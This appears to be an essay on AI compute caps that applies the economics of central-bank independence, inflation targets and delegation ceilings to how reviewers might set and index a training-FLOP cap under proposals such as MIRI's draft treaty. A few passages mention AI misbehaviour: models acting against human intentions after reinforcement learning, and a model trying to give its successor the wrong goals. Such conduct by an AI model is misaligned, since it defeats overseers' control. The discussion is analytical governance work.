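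*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of how to cheat. A company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this, but they might struggle to tell whether a new way of dividing text into pieces, or a training goal other than predicting the next piece, was an honest improvement or a trick. Davidmanheim points out that the figures aren't comparable even without cheating, because Anthropic divides text into smaller pieces than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per piece and makes its models look closer to any common limit.

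Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what models learn afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored higher.

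A limit on loss could still be useful. Larsen and colleagues favour trying one, because they expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard. Their argument is reasonable for a voluntary industry standard but weaker for a rule meant to bind regulators, since somebody has to decide what counts as gaming and when to change the measure.

### How a cap would change research

Robert Lucas (1976) raised the more general problem that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so estimates of how they behaved under past policies may not hold under a new one. The link between higher inflation and lower unemployment, for example, stopped holding once governments tried to exploit it and workers came to expect the inflation.

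Estimates of efficiency gains based on past growth might be too low, because a cap would push companies towards efficiency research. A cap indexed to measured efficiency can respond to the faster growth, but it may also cause some of it.

Indexing would weaken this incentive compared with a preset schedule. Under a schedule, a company that doubles its efficiency can keep training models with twice the effective compute it would otherwise have. Under an indexed cap, the next adjustment removes the gain. The company still wants to be more efficient than its rivals, because they all face the same cap, but the industry gains only until the adjustment. Soviet planners similarly raised a factory's quota after a good year, and managers learned to hold back output. AI companies might do less efficiency research, which would help the regulator, or do as much as before and conceal the results, which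 would be worse than having no index.

Research would also move towards whatever the index doesn't count. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap that counted compute in every stage of training would close this gap, but companies could still improve models by letting them reason longer when people use them.

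Limits on use wouldn't stop people from inventing better methods either. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused discoveries would add to the overhang while a limit lasted, and that others could steal them. An indexed cap would reflect these discoveries only if regulators knew about them.

### Recalibrating the cap by testing models

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published proposal to an indexed cap. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise a compute threshold, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the panel could lower the threshold. For instance, if a model used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to match performance that had previously taken 10^24, the threshold might fall fivefold.

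Al Ramiah and colleagues don't think tests should decide directly whether a model is too dangerous to train, because a test can't cover risks that nobody has thought of. For calibration, tests only have to show that two models are about equally capable, even if nobody knows everything that either can do. The researchers still recommend a substantial safety margin until tests become more precise, and they leave open which tests to use.

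A working cap would make this easier in one respect. Models currently outgrow a benchmark within a year or two, so researchers have to keep linking old tests to new ones. If the cap held capability steady, tests of the same difficulty would stay useful for much longer, though regulators would need new questions to keep models from learning the answers.

Current measures are rough. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which the AI Futures Project suggests as a possible basis for adjusting companies' minimum allocations of compute. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since September 2024. Epoch AI's 90% interval for one early reasoning model, o1-mini, runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to more than four months of progress at that pace. Monthly adjustments would mostly reflect this noise unless regulators averaged over several models.

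The regulator would also have to measure efficiency at the scale of the cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model at a time, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If the regulator measured the gain in the larger run and used it to lower a cap of 10^20 FLOP, the new cap would be about 3.6 times too low.

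For reporting duties, a simpler version might be enough. After President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, one suggestion was to translate that figure into the capability that ordinary methods could achieve with that much compute, so that a developer who reached the same capability with less compute would also have to report. Critics thought that complex thresholds would be harder to enforce and that a reporting rule only needs to cover the leading models. The extra complexity is easier to justify for a cap, whose purpose is to hold capability at a fixed level.

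Anthropic has already revised its own advice without a formula. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported California's law, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most. An index that assumed efficiency grew sixfold a year would take about 15 months to make the same tenfold cut. But Anthropic had its own secret figures, which a public index would have lacked.

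### Choosing the measure

An index almost completely removes the kind of judgement used in the overbuilding model, where reviewers raise the cap because they dislike seeing chips idle. The indexed formula doesn't include idle chips. Once governments have agreed on the measure, the target and the weight of one half, the cap follows from the data. Companies can't expect to loosen it by building more data centres unless they think someone will change the formula.

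The choice of efficiency measure could change the cap more than many years of ordinary reviews. Starting from 10^24 FLOP with no excess, the same formula would produce a cap of 1.1 × 10^23 after two years using the threefold estimate of yearly gains, and 2.8 × 10^20 using the 60-fold one. Both estimates come from serious attempts to measure efficiency, and to choose between them, regulators would have to judge which models are dangerous and how people would build them.

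Officials tempted to relax the cap could therefore be tempted to loosen the efficiency measure instead. Argentina, for example, had linked part of its government debt to consumer prices, so lower official inflation meant smaller payments to bondholders. In 2007 the government replaced the officials in charge of the price index. The formula for the debt did not change, but for several years the official inflation rate stayed near 10% while private and provincial estimates were often above 20%.

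Governments could make interference harder by writing the measure into a treaty, but then nobody could easily repair it when tests became obsolete or companies found a way around it. In the United States, Congress largely left the Bureau of Labor Statistics to correct the errors that the Boskin Commission had identified in the consumer price index. The bureau made several technical changes, one of which lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1999. Each change reduced future benefit payments without a vote, and people accepted the changes mainly because they trusted the bureau.

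## Would an independent expert body keep the commitment?

Most rich countries transferred discretion over interest rates to officials whom ministers can't easily overrule or dismiss, and never bound their central banks to a formula. Governments could give independent reviewers the same kind of discretion over a compute cap.

Independence alone doesn't solve the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. Impartial reviewers in the overbuilding model still set the cap too high because they dislike waste, and an independent central banker who shared the public's wish for more output would still create too much inflation. Economists therefore asked what kind of person should run an independent central bank, and with what incentives.

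### A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Workers and firms know the banker's priorities, so they expect low inflation when they sign contracts, and the banker has little desire to surprise them with higher inflation.

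The drawback appears when a shock hits the economy after the contracts are signed. Using the earlier numbers (b = 1, λ = 0.5, k = 4), suppose a shock is equally likely to lower output by 3 points (a bad year) or raise it by 3 (a good year). In a bad year, some unexpected inflation saves jobs. A banker with the public's priorities lets inflation rise 1 point above its average, so output falls by only 2 points. A banker who cares only about inflation does nothing, and output falls by the full 3.

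If the banker gives output a weight of λ′ instead of 0.5, average inflation is 4λ′, and the banker offsets a fraction λ′/(1 + λ′) of each shock. Lowering λ′ therefore reduces average inflation but makes output less stable. The λ′ that best serves the public's priorities is about 0.14.

| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Inflation in a bad year | Output in a bad year | Public's average loss |
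|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with the public's priorities (λ′ = 0.5) | 2% | 3% | −2 | 7.5 |
| Rogoff's banker (λ′ = 0.14) | 0.56% | 0.93% | −2.6 | 5.96 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (λ′ = 0) | 0% | 0% | −3 | 6.25 |
| Banker with the public's priorities and a penalty for inflation | 0% | 1% | −2 | 5.5 |

*Output is in percentage points relative to its natural level.*

The third banker does worse than the second, which illustrates Rogoff's general result that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite.

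The last row comes from Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995). Walsh leaves the banker's priorities alone and uses a contract to tie the banker's reward to inflation. In this example, the banker loses 2 for each point of inflation. Under the best plan, a little more surprise inflation would be worth 2 per point to the banker in good years and bad, so the penalty cancels the temptation without changing the response to shocks. Walsh proves that the contract works even if the central bank knows things that nobody else does.

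New Zealand came closest to trying Walsh's contract. A 1989 law made the governor of its central bank personally answerable for missing an inflation target agreed with the government. When inflation rose above the target in the mid-1990s, the governor kept his job. Bennett McCallum had objected that somebody has to enforce such a contract, and a government that benefits from surprise inflation has little reason to punish the banker for it. The contract may therefore only move the temptation to inflate from the bank to the ministry.

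A plain inflation target is easier to arrange. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that a suitable target can remove the excess inflation, although the bank may overshoot the target on average. In the simple example, a government that wants zero inflation would set a target of −2%, and the bank would give in to temptation and deliver zero.

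### Who chooses the goal

Rogoff's banker has different goals from the government and is free to pursue them. Many countries separate goal independence, the freedom to choose what policy should achieve, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to achieve it. *Central bank independence* (Walsh, 2005) gives the Bank of England as an example of a bank with only instrument independence. The British government sets the inflation target, and the bank sets whatever interest rate it thinks will meet it. The Federal Reserve has both to a large degree, because its legal goals, such as "maximum employment", are so vague that its officials have to decide what they mean.

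Debelle (2017), in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, defends the British arrangement, which he and Stanley Fischer had recommended in 1994. He argues that elected politicians can choose the central bank's goal and hold it accountable for meeting that goal, while the bank isn't tempted to overheat the economy before an election. Debelle was deputy governor of Australia's central bank when he gave this assessment, so he had an interest in the conclusion.

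Under a compute cap, governments would decide how capable models may be, and reviewers would set the FLOP limit that keeps models below that level. But without an agreed measure of capability, reviewers who choose how to measure it would partly set the goal themselves, as Federal Reserve officials do.

### A reviewer who fears AI more than governments do

Applied to compute caps, Rogoff's idea is to appoint reviewers who worry about AI more than the governments appointing them do. In the overbuilding model, governments could appoint reviewers who give safety twenty times the weight of idle capacity, instead of twice. The cap would then settle at 10^24.05 FLOP, close to the 10^24 that governments wanted, because companies would know the reviewers' priorities and build less.

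These cautious reviewers would respond too little to an emergency. Suppose a pandemic makes leaving capacity unused three times as harmful, because a larger model could help design a vaccine. The best plan governments could have fixed in advance would raise the cap to about 10^24.4 FLOP until the emergency ended. The reviewers would stop at 10^24.14, a little over half as much. They would also react too strongly to alarming evidence. If researchers found the safe cap was a quarter of what everyone had believed, the reviewers would cut the cap about 25% further than the governments' best plan would.

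Both errors are modest, but the example assumes that reviewers and governments agree on the safe cap and differ only in how much they mind missing it. Someone who fears AI more would probably also choose a lower safe cap. Excessive strictness does more harm here than in monetary policy, because a cap that is too low deprives people of useful models for as long as it lasts. If the reviewers thought 10^23 was safe, they would set a cap of about 10^23.05, and the governments' loss would be 1.40, almost twice the 0.75 they would suffer from reviewers who gave in to temptation. Appointing the reviewers helps governments only if the governments' safe cap is less than about 3.5 times the reviewers'.

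Scher and colleagues want a careful process for major revisions, partly because overzealous officials might impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for almost no benefit.

With Svensson's target, governments would not have to find someone with the right fears. Governments that want a cap of 10^24 would tell ordinary reviewers to aim for 10^23.5 and expect them to end up at 10^24. Governments would have to know how strongly reviewers will be tempted to exceed the target, and companies that learned of the arrangement might lobby to have the official target treated as a formality.

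Walsh's contract looks harder to copy. Inflation figures come out every month, so a government soon learns whether its central banker is doing well. A catastrophe caused by AI may never happen, or may happen long after the responsible reviewers have retired. A bonus for each year without disaster would reward careless and careful reviewers equally until a disaster happened. Governments could instead penalise reviewers for letting measured effective compute rise, but that contract would depend on how accurate the measurements were.

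### Do independent central banks keep inflation low?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least. The paper found little evidence that independence affected the level or variability of growth and unemployment. Independence therefore appeared to lower inflation without harming growth or employment, but the finding also counts against Rogoff's account, in which a strict central banker makes output less stable.

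In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries across four decades. A bank scored higher if its head had a long term and the government couldn't dismiss that person, if the bank made policy without ministers, if its main legal goal was stable prices, and if the law restricted its lending to the government. In the 1980s, Switzerland and Germany scored highest, and Poland and Yugoslavia lowest.

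The effect looked large. According to *Central bank independence*, figures from the inflationary 1970s imply that inflation was about four percentage points lower with a central bank like Germany's Bundesbank than with one that had the Bank of England's old status. But scores for legal independence didn't predict inflation in developing countries, where practice often departs from the law. Inflation there was higher where central banks changed governors more often, which could mean that political interference causes inflation or that governments fire governors who fail to stop it.

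Adam Posen argued in 1993 that the studies had cause and effect wrong. In his view, a country gets both low inflation and an independent central bank when powerful groups oppose inflation, and independence achieves nothing without them. Germans, who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, might have had low inflation under almost any central bank law. In 1997 Campillo and Miron took account of other differences between countries and found that independence explained little about why inflation differed between them.

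Later research has partly restored the original result. Debelle reports that Ed Balls and co-authors added twenty years of data and still found lower inflation where central banks could choose their instruments freely. Economists have also compiled yearly records of changes in central bank laws and looked for changes that a country's own inflation didn't cause. The link between independence and lower inflation held up in this test across 65 countries. But Debelle concedes that the case for rich countries rests mostly on assertion, because nobody can observe what would have happened without independence. He also points out that Germany lost at least as much output in its recessions as countries with less independent banks did in theirs. If people had fully trusted the Bundesbank, it should have been able to lower inflation with less lost output.

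Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, offer a reason why the results vary so much. They found that central bank reforms reduced inflation mainly in countries with intermediate limits on politicians' power. Their explanation is that reforms have little to fix where courts and legislatures already restrain politicians, and that politicians ignore reforms where nothing restrains them. Even in the intermediate countries, politicians who could no longer print money might spend more instead, which the researchers call a seesaw effect.

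Compute caps could have a seesaw effect too, because a government that couldn't move the cap might press for wider exemptions or a narrower definition of a training run. Posen's argument is more worrying. If he is right, independent reviewers could hold a strict cap only while some organised group wanted them to. People notice inflation every time they shop, and savers and lenders have money at stake, but the reviewers would need support through long periods in which nothing visibly went wrong.

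### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

By law, an American president can remove a governor of the Federal Reserve only "for cause". Since August 2025, Donald Trump has been trying to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. She denies it and says the president wants to force the Federal Reserve to cut borrowing costs.

The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case on June 29, 2026. Six of the nine justices held that presidents may dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, overturning a 91-year-old precedent (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). But the court voted 5 to 4 to let Fed Governor Lisa Cook keep her post while her lawsuit continues (Almazora, 2026, *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*). The court gave the Federal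 Reserve some independence but did not define how much (Associated Press, 2026, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*).

The court also left open whether the allegation counts as cause. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), a footnote allows Trump to try again to fire Cook after giving her notice and a chance to respond. The White House then set up a committee of three Trump officials, including the president's top economic adviser, to recommend whether to fire her. It first demanded that she appear in early November. On November 17 she refused to attend a hearing planned for December, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made.

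Politics has protected the Federal Reserve as much as the law has. Jerome Powell stayed on the board as a governor after Kevin Warsh replaced him as chair, and Williams (2026) thinks this could lead to a power struggle (*Who really controls the Fed board?*). In November, Democrats won the Senate, which has to confirm any new governor. Nick Timiraos of the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026), thinks this may be the strongest check yet on Trump's attempt to reshape the Fed.

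An American agency that reviewed compute caps would have less protection from the president than the Federal Reserve has. Congress could bar the president from dismissing reviewers without cause, but courts would probably strike down that restriction under the June ruling. A president could then replace any reviewer who refused to raise the cap.

### How independent is MIRI's technical body?

MIRI's draft treaty divides control of the cap between a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, and an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. The technical body can test models that developers have trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. Any Council member can veto a change.

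If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus, so either government can block an extension. Nothing in the draft's article on these powers stops the Director-General from issuing the same change again on the thirty-first day, but the Council can recall the Director-General.

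| | Federal Reserve | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The bank's own committee | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes it |
| Length of term | 14 years for governors | Four years, renewable once |
| Removal | Only for cause | Recall by the Council, with no grounds required |
| Budget | Income from its own operations | Adopted and funded by the Council's members |
| Goal | Full employment and stable prices | Preventing superintelligence |

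The Director-General would rank low on most of the features that Cukierman and colleagues scored. The nearest monetary equivalent is probably the Bank of England before 1997, when it advised and a minister set the interest rate. The Director-General has somewhat more security than the table suggests, because the Council decides such matters by consensus, so neither government could order a recall alone. But either could refuse a second term, which gives a first-term Director-General a reason to please both.

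The thirty-day power is useful against a sudden danger, such as a new training method that makes the existing cap unsafe. It does nothing to prevent overbuilding, because a company deciding whether to build a data centre cares where the cap will be in several years, and the Council controls that. The company could also wait a month for a cut to lapse, then use ten thousand H100 chips to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

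Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty resists short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, because the Council's members must agree to any relaxation. Two rival governments with separate vetoes seem harder to sway than one. The protection would be weakest when both had idle data centres, since both would then want a higher cap. But either government could also veto every cut. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, the effective cap would then be 216 times higher by the first of the treaty's three-yearly review conferences.

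Another provision makes this drift less dangerous. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side can refuse. A government that failed to get the cap lowered could still block individual runs, including its rival's, so disagreement leads to less training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 need no approval, and sixteen H100 chips can complete one in about a week. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, such a run would match a present-day run of 10^24 after about two and a half years. The draft relies on its research restrictions to keep efficiency from rising that fast.

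Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the technical body was doing its job. Central banks have earned trust partly by publishing forecasts and answering questions from legislators. MIRI's *Summary* says its draft keeps details of the model tests secret unless the Director-General decides that releasing them is necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. There are good reasons not to publish a guide to dangerous capabilities, but companies and the public couldn't easily tell whether the Council had vetoed a cut because the evidence was weak or because its members wanted to use their chips.

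### Favouritism and expert judgement

Inspectors with the power to refuse any run could use it against companies they dislike. The AI Futures Project considers this problem in its proposals for American regulation, which compare uniform limits on how companies use their compute with expert risk assessment.

Under the second approach, the government would appoint several outside groups and give them the same access to AI companies that employees have. Each group would estimate how much risk a company's operations would create over a coming period, and the government would forbid the company to exceed a limit, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. The AI Futures Project derives the 1% from an illustration in which three companies share a total risk of about 40%. It admits that this is enormous compared with the limit for aircraft, which is one catastrophic failure per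 billion flight hours.

A uniform limit is harder to abuse than a risk assessment. Every frontier company faces the same limit, so a government can't use it to punish one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a violation, but investigators could compare its compute records with the limit. A biased risk assessment is much harder to expose, because it depends on the assessor's judgement and nobody can prove what an honest assessor would have concluded. The AI Futures Project made this argument about shares of compute, but it applies equally to a cap in FLOP, at least while nobody grants exemptions. MIRI's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and anything else the Director-General considers safe.

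Using several assessors helps less than one might expect, because the AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of their estimates, and a single corrupt assessor can shift an average. Suppose five assessors have equal weight, the limit is 1%, and an honest estimate for some company is 1.2%. If four assessors report honestly and the fifth reports slightly less than 0.2%, the average drops below 1% and the company passes. The median would stay at 1.2% unless at least three assessors were corrupt.

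The AI Futures Project still regards expert assessment as the best system if governments can run it well, because the pace of progress is only a rough guide to danger. Holding capabilities research to a fixed share of compute gains most of its extra time while AI systems are relatively weak, but extra time is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and the systems can help with safety research. Companies also get credit under a risk limit for precautions that don't count under a compute limit. If a company caught its model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, slowing down would help somewhat, but withdrawing the model would help more. A company might also accept a much safer training method that needed ten times the compute, a choice that a risk limit would encourage and a FLOP cap would discourage.

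Even in a well-run system, assessors who look only a few months ahead would give companies little credit for safety research whose benefits come years later, and they might overlook the risk that a rival steals or copies a model. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with simple limits and moving to risk assessment as governments gain experience. Its main reason for waiting is that competent assessors barely exist yet. Experience wouldn't remove the objection about favouritism, because a government that had learned to assess risk well would also know how to skew an assessment without being caught.

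## How much discretion should reviewers have?

Governments could write a limit into law and let reviewers set any cap within it. This is a compromise between a fixed schedule and full discretion. Economists have worked out when it works better than either alternative, and how tight the limit should be.

### A ceiling on inflation

In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) studied a central bank that, after workers agree on their wages, privately learns how harmful inflation would be at the moment and chooses an inflation rate. The bank wants what is best for society but faces the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described. It needs some freedom to use what it knows, but with complete freedom it would keep claiming that the economy needed a stimulus.

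Athey and colleagues find that the best arrangement is for the law to set the highest permitted inflation rate and let the bank choose any rate up to it. A more elaborate scheme, in which next year's limits depend on what the bank reported this year, would do no better. They assume that the bank shares society's goals, so a later punishment would hurt the public as much as the bank.

In their main example, the bank's loss is

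**L = ½(U + πᵉ − π)² + ½(π − θ)²**

Here U + πᵉ − π is unemployment, and θ is the inflation rate that would be best if unemployment didn't matter. Only the bank sees θ. U is the unemployment rate when people forecast inflation correctly, and it measures the temptation. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, their formula gives these ceilings:

| Temptation (U) | Highest permitted inflation | How often the bank hits the ceiling |
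|---|---|---|
| 0 | No ceiling needed | Never |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 1 or more | 0 | Always |

The bank gets less discretion as temptation, U, grows, and none once U is as large as the biggest fall in inflation that its private knowledge could justify. If that knowledge mattered more, so that θ ranged from −2 to 2, the bank would keep some discretion until U reached 2.

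The result needs several assumptions. A higher θ must always make inflation more attractive, and this year's θ must not help predict next year's. The probabilities must also follow a fairly regular pattern, such as an even spread or a bell curve. Athey and colleagues give examples with irregular probabilities in which the best scheme does depend on past reports.

The most important condition for giving a central bank discretion is that it knows something others don't. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion* asks why central banks get so much more freedom than environmental regulators, who mostly apply rules that legislators wrote. If a bank has no special knowledge, Kehoe says in the paper, society can simply tell it what to do.

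### The best limit in a simple case

Jain and Roy's *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the exact solution to a still simpler example, which economists have used since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. The right policy is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the reviewer sees this number, and the reviewer wants a policy higher by b. Society's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the right one.

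A fixed rule does best in the middle, at 0.5, with an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. A reviewer with full discretion always overshoots by b, so the loss is b². Under a ceiling of c, the reviewer overshoots by b until the right policy reaches c − b, and chooses c from then on. The expected loss is

**b²(c − b) + ⅓[b³ + (1 − c)³]**

The term b²(c − b) covers the cases in which the reviewer stays below the ceiling, and the rest covers those in which the ceiling binds. Differentiating with respect to c and setting the result to zero gives b² = (1 − c)², so

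**c = 1 − b**, with an expected loss of **b² − (4/3)b³**

If b is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8. It binds whenever the right policy lies between 0.6 and 1, a range centered on 0.8, so it is too high about as often as it is too low.

| Reviewer's bias (b) | Best ceiling | Loss: fixed rule | Loss: full discretion | Loss: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
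| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

If society could choose only between a fixed rule and full discretion, it should switch to the rule once b passes 0.29. A ceiling does better than both until b reaches 0.5. At that point, the lowest policy the reviewer would ever want is 0.5, so the reviewer has no freedom left. The ceiling helps most when b is near 0.29, where it cuts the loss by 38%.

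Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reached a similar answer from a different problem. They asked how people who expect to be tempted to overspend should bind themselves when they don't yet know what they will need. They found that the best plan always includes a minimum amount of saving, because people gain nothing useful from the freedom to spend more than any real need could justify.

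The same mathematics applies to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. Suppose it overvalues spending by 25%, and the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best limit is the amount citizens would choose if the true value were 1.25. This limit binds whenever the true value exceeds 1, and 1.25 is the average value in those cases. The more the government overvalues spending, the tighter the limit should be. If high needs are much rarer than moderate ones, it can help to forbid some intermediate amounts as well as capping spending.

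### Reviewers who may only go lower

For compute, the law would set the highest cap allowed in each year, and reviewers could choose that cap or a lower one. No published proposal describes this arrangement in detail, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP is right today and should fall in proportion to efficiency gains. Ho's interval for the yearly gain is a factor of 2 to 50, which puts next year's right cap between 10^22.3 and 10^23.7. Suppose also that every exponent in that range is equally likely. Reviewers will know the right cap next year, but they dislike idle chips and will want an exponent 0.5 higher than the right one, as in the overbuilding model.

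The best ceiling is 10^23.2 (1.6 × 10^23) FLOP, half an order of magnitude below the top of the range. The best fixed cap is 10^23 FLOP, the middle of the range. If governments set the limits several years ahead and the yearly gain stays the same, the comparison between the ceiling and the fixed cap changes quickly.

| Years ahead | Best fixed cap | Best ceiling | Loss: fixed cap | Loss: full discretion | Loss: ceiling |
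|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^23 | 10^23.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 10^22 | 10^22.9 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 10^21 | 10^22.6 | 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

For the coming year, a fixed cap does better than full discretion and almost as well as the ceiling. By the third year, the fixed cap's loss is about seven times the ceiling's, because the forecast error has grown while the reviewers' bias has stayed the same. After the first year, the ceiling only halves annually, in case efficiency improves slowly. Reviewers make the rest of the cut, because even lenient reviewers want a lower cap when efficiency rises.

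This arrangement works best in the case governments fear most. Suppose efficiency rises 100-fold in the first year, which is outside the forecast range. The right cap would then be 10^22. A fixed cap of 10^23 would be ten times too loose, while the reviewers would choose 10^22.5, about three times too loose.

The calculation assumes that a cap that is too loose is no worse than one that is too tight by the same factor. If looseness is nine times as harmful, as in the earlier example, reviewers should have far less freedom, and none once their bias reaches a tenth of the range instead of half. For next year's cap, that threshold is a bias of 0.14, or a cap 38% too high. Reviewers with a bias of 0.5 would get no say over the caps for the first three years. Reviewers who shared the governments' fear of a loose cap would probably have a smaller bias, so they could have more freedom.

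Athey and colleagues also point out that a ceiling should change with publicly observable information. Governments could lower the ceiling by formula as measured efficiency rose, and leave reviewers to judge what outsiders can't see, such as confidential test results and unpublished training methods. Better public data would weaken the case for discretion. If an index narrowed next year's range to a factor of six, or 0.78 on this scale, reviewers with a bias of 0.5 should have no discretion, even if a ceiling that was too loose did as much harm as one that was too tight.

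A lower ceiling would also discourage overbuilding. The delegation example omits this benefit, so governments should set the ceiling somewhat below the level these calculations give.

### When a ceiling is the wrong limit

A ceiling does nothing about reviewers who are too strict. If a reviewer in the delegation example wants a policy 0.2 too low, a ceiling of 0.8 never binds, and the loss is 0.040, as under full discretion. With a bias of 0.4 towards strictness, the loss is 0.16, almost twice that of a fixed rule. A floor limits this loss. With a floor of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.8, a bias of 0.2 in either direction gives a loss of 0.029, so governments that can't predict the direction lose nothing by setting both. Fujiwara's *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model* likewise finds that a central bank needs an upper and a lower bound in a model where firms' prices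 depend on expected inflation, and that both bounds should depend on past events.

But a floor under a compute cap would force reviewers to allow training runs they considered dangerous. Governments might reasonably accept some excess strictness to avoid that, particularly if they could dismiss reviewers who went too far.

Bad forecasts can also lead governments to set the ceiling too high or too low. In the delegation example with b = 0.2, the loss from a ceiling that is too high is at most 0.040, because at worst the reviewer has full discretion. A ceiling of 0.6 gives the same loss, and one below about 0.4 is worse than a good fixed rule. Governments that are unsure should therefore err towards a higher ceiling, unless caps that are too loose do much more harm than caps that are too tight. The compute example already allows for slow progress, but if efficiency stopped rising altogether,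 its ceiling would be 25 times too tight after three years and reviewers couldn't raise it.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a government that does not know which policies are likely to be right and wants to limit the worst possible loss. For such a government, a ceiling gives no better guarantee than full discretion if b is at most 0.5, and no better than a fixed rule if b is larger. Any rule that lets the reviewer respond to circumstances leaves some case in which the reviewer errs by the full b. Choosing the limits by lottery improves the guarantee, but for b = 0.2 it lowers the worst expected loss only from 0.040 to 0.039, which seems too little to justify putting a lottery into a treaty.

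A more practical worry is that the bias may not be constant. *Random Cap* (2026), a related paper on delegation, calls the assumption of constant bias economically restrictive and notes that other kinds of bias may need both upper and lower bounds. In the overbuilding model, the bias would be largest just when the cap most needed to fall. Suppose companies' data centres exactly match last year's cap of 10^24. If a twofold cut were needed, reviewers with the usual weights would make a 1.6-fold cut, but if a 50-fold cut were needed, they would make only about a 14-fold one. A ceiling would restrain them in years of slow progress, when their bias is smallest. Over Ho's range, the best ceiling would reduce the expected loss only from 0.129 to 0.123. The expected loss under a fixed cap would be 0.163, so most of the improvement over a fixed cap would come from the reviewers' knowledge rather than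 the ceiling.

### Paying to break the limit

Athey and colleagues suggest adding escape clauses for events that nobody foresaw. It is hard to stop officials from using these clauses whenever it suits them. A rule can discourage this by limiting how long a departure lasts, as MIRI's draft does with its thirty-day emergency power, or by attaching a penalty to departures.

In 1992, the political economist Susanne Lohmann analysed an escape clause that a government can use only by accepting political damage. As Lohmann (2003) summarises the idea in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, the government appoints a strict central banker but can overrule or dismiss the banker. In ordinary times, the damage would outweigh the benefit. In a severe crisis, the banker can see that the government is about to step in, and gives way just enough to make that unnecessary. This makes policy more flexible without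 the government ever having to use the clause.

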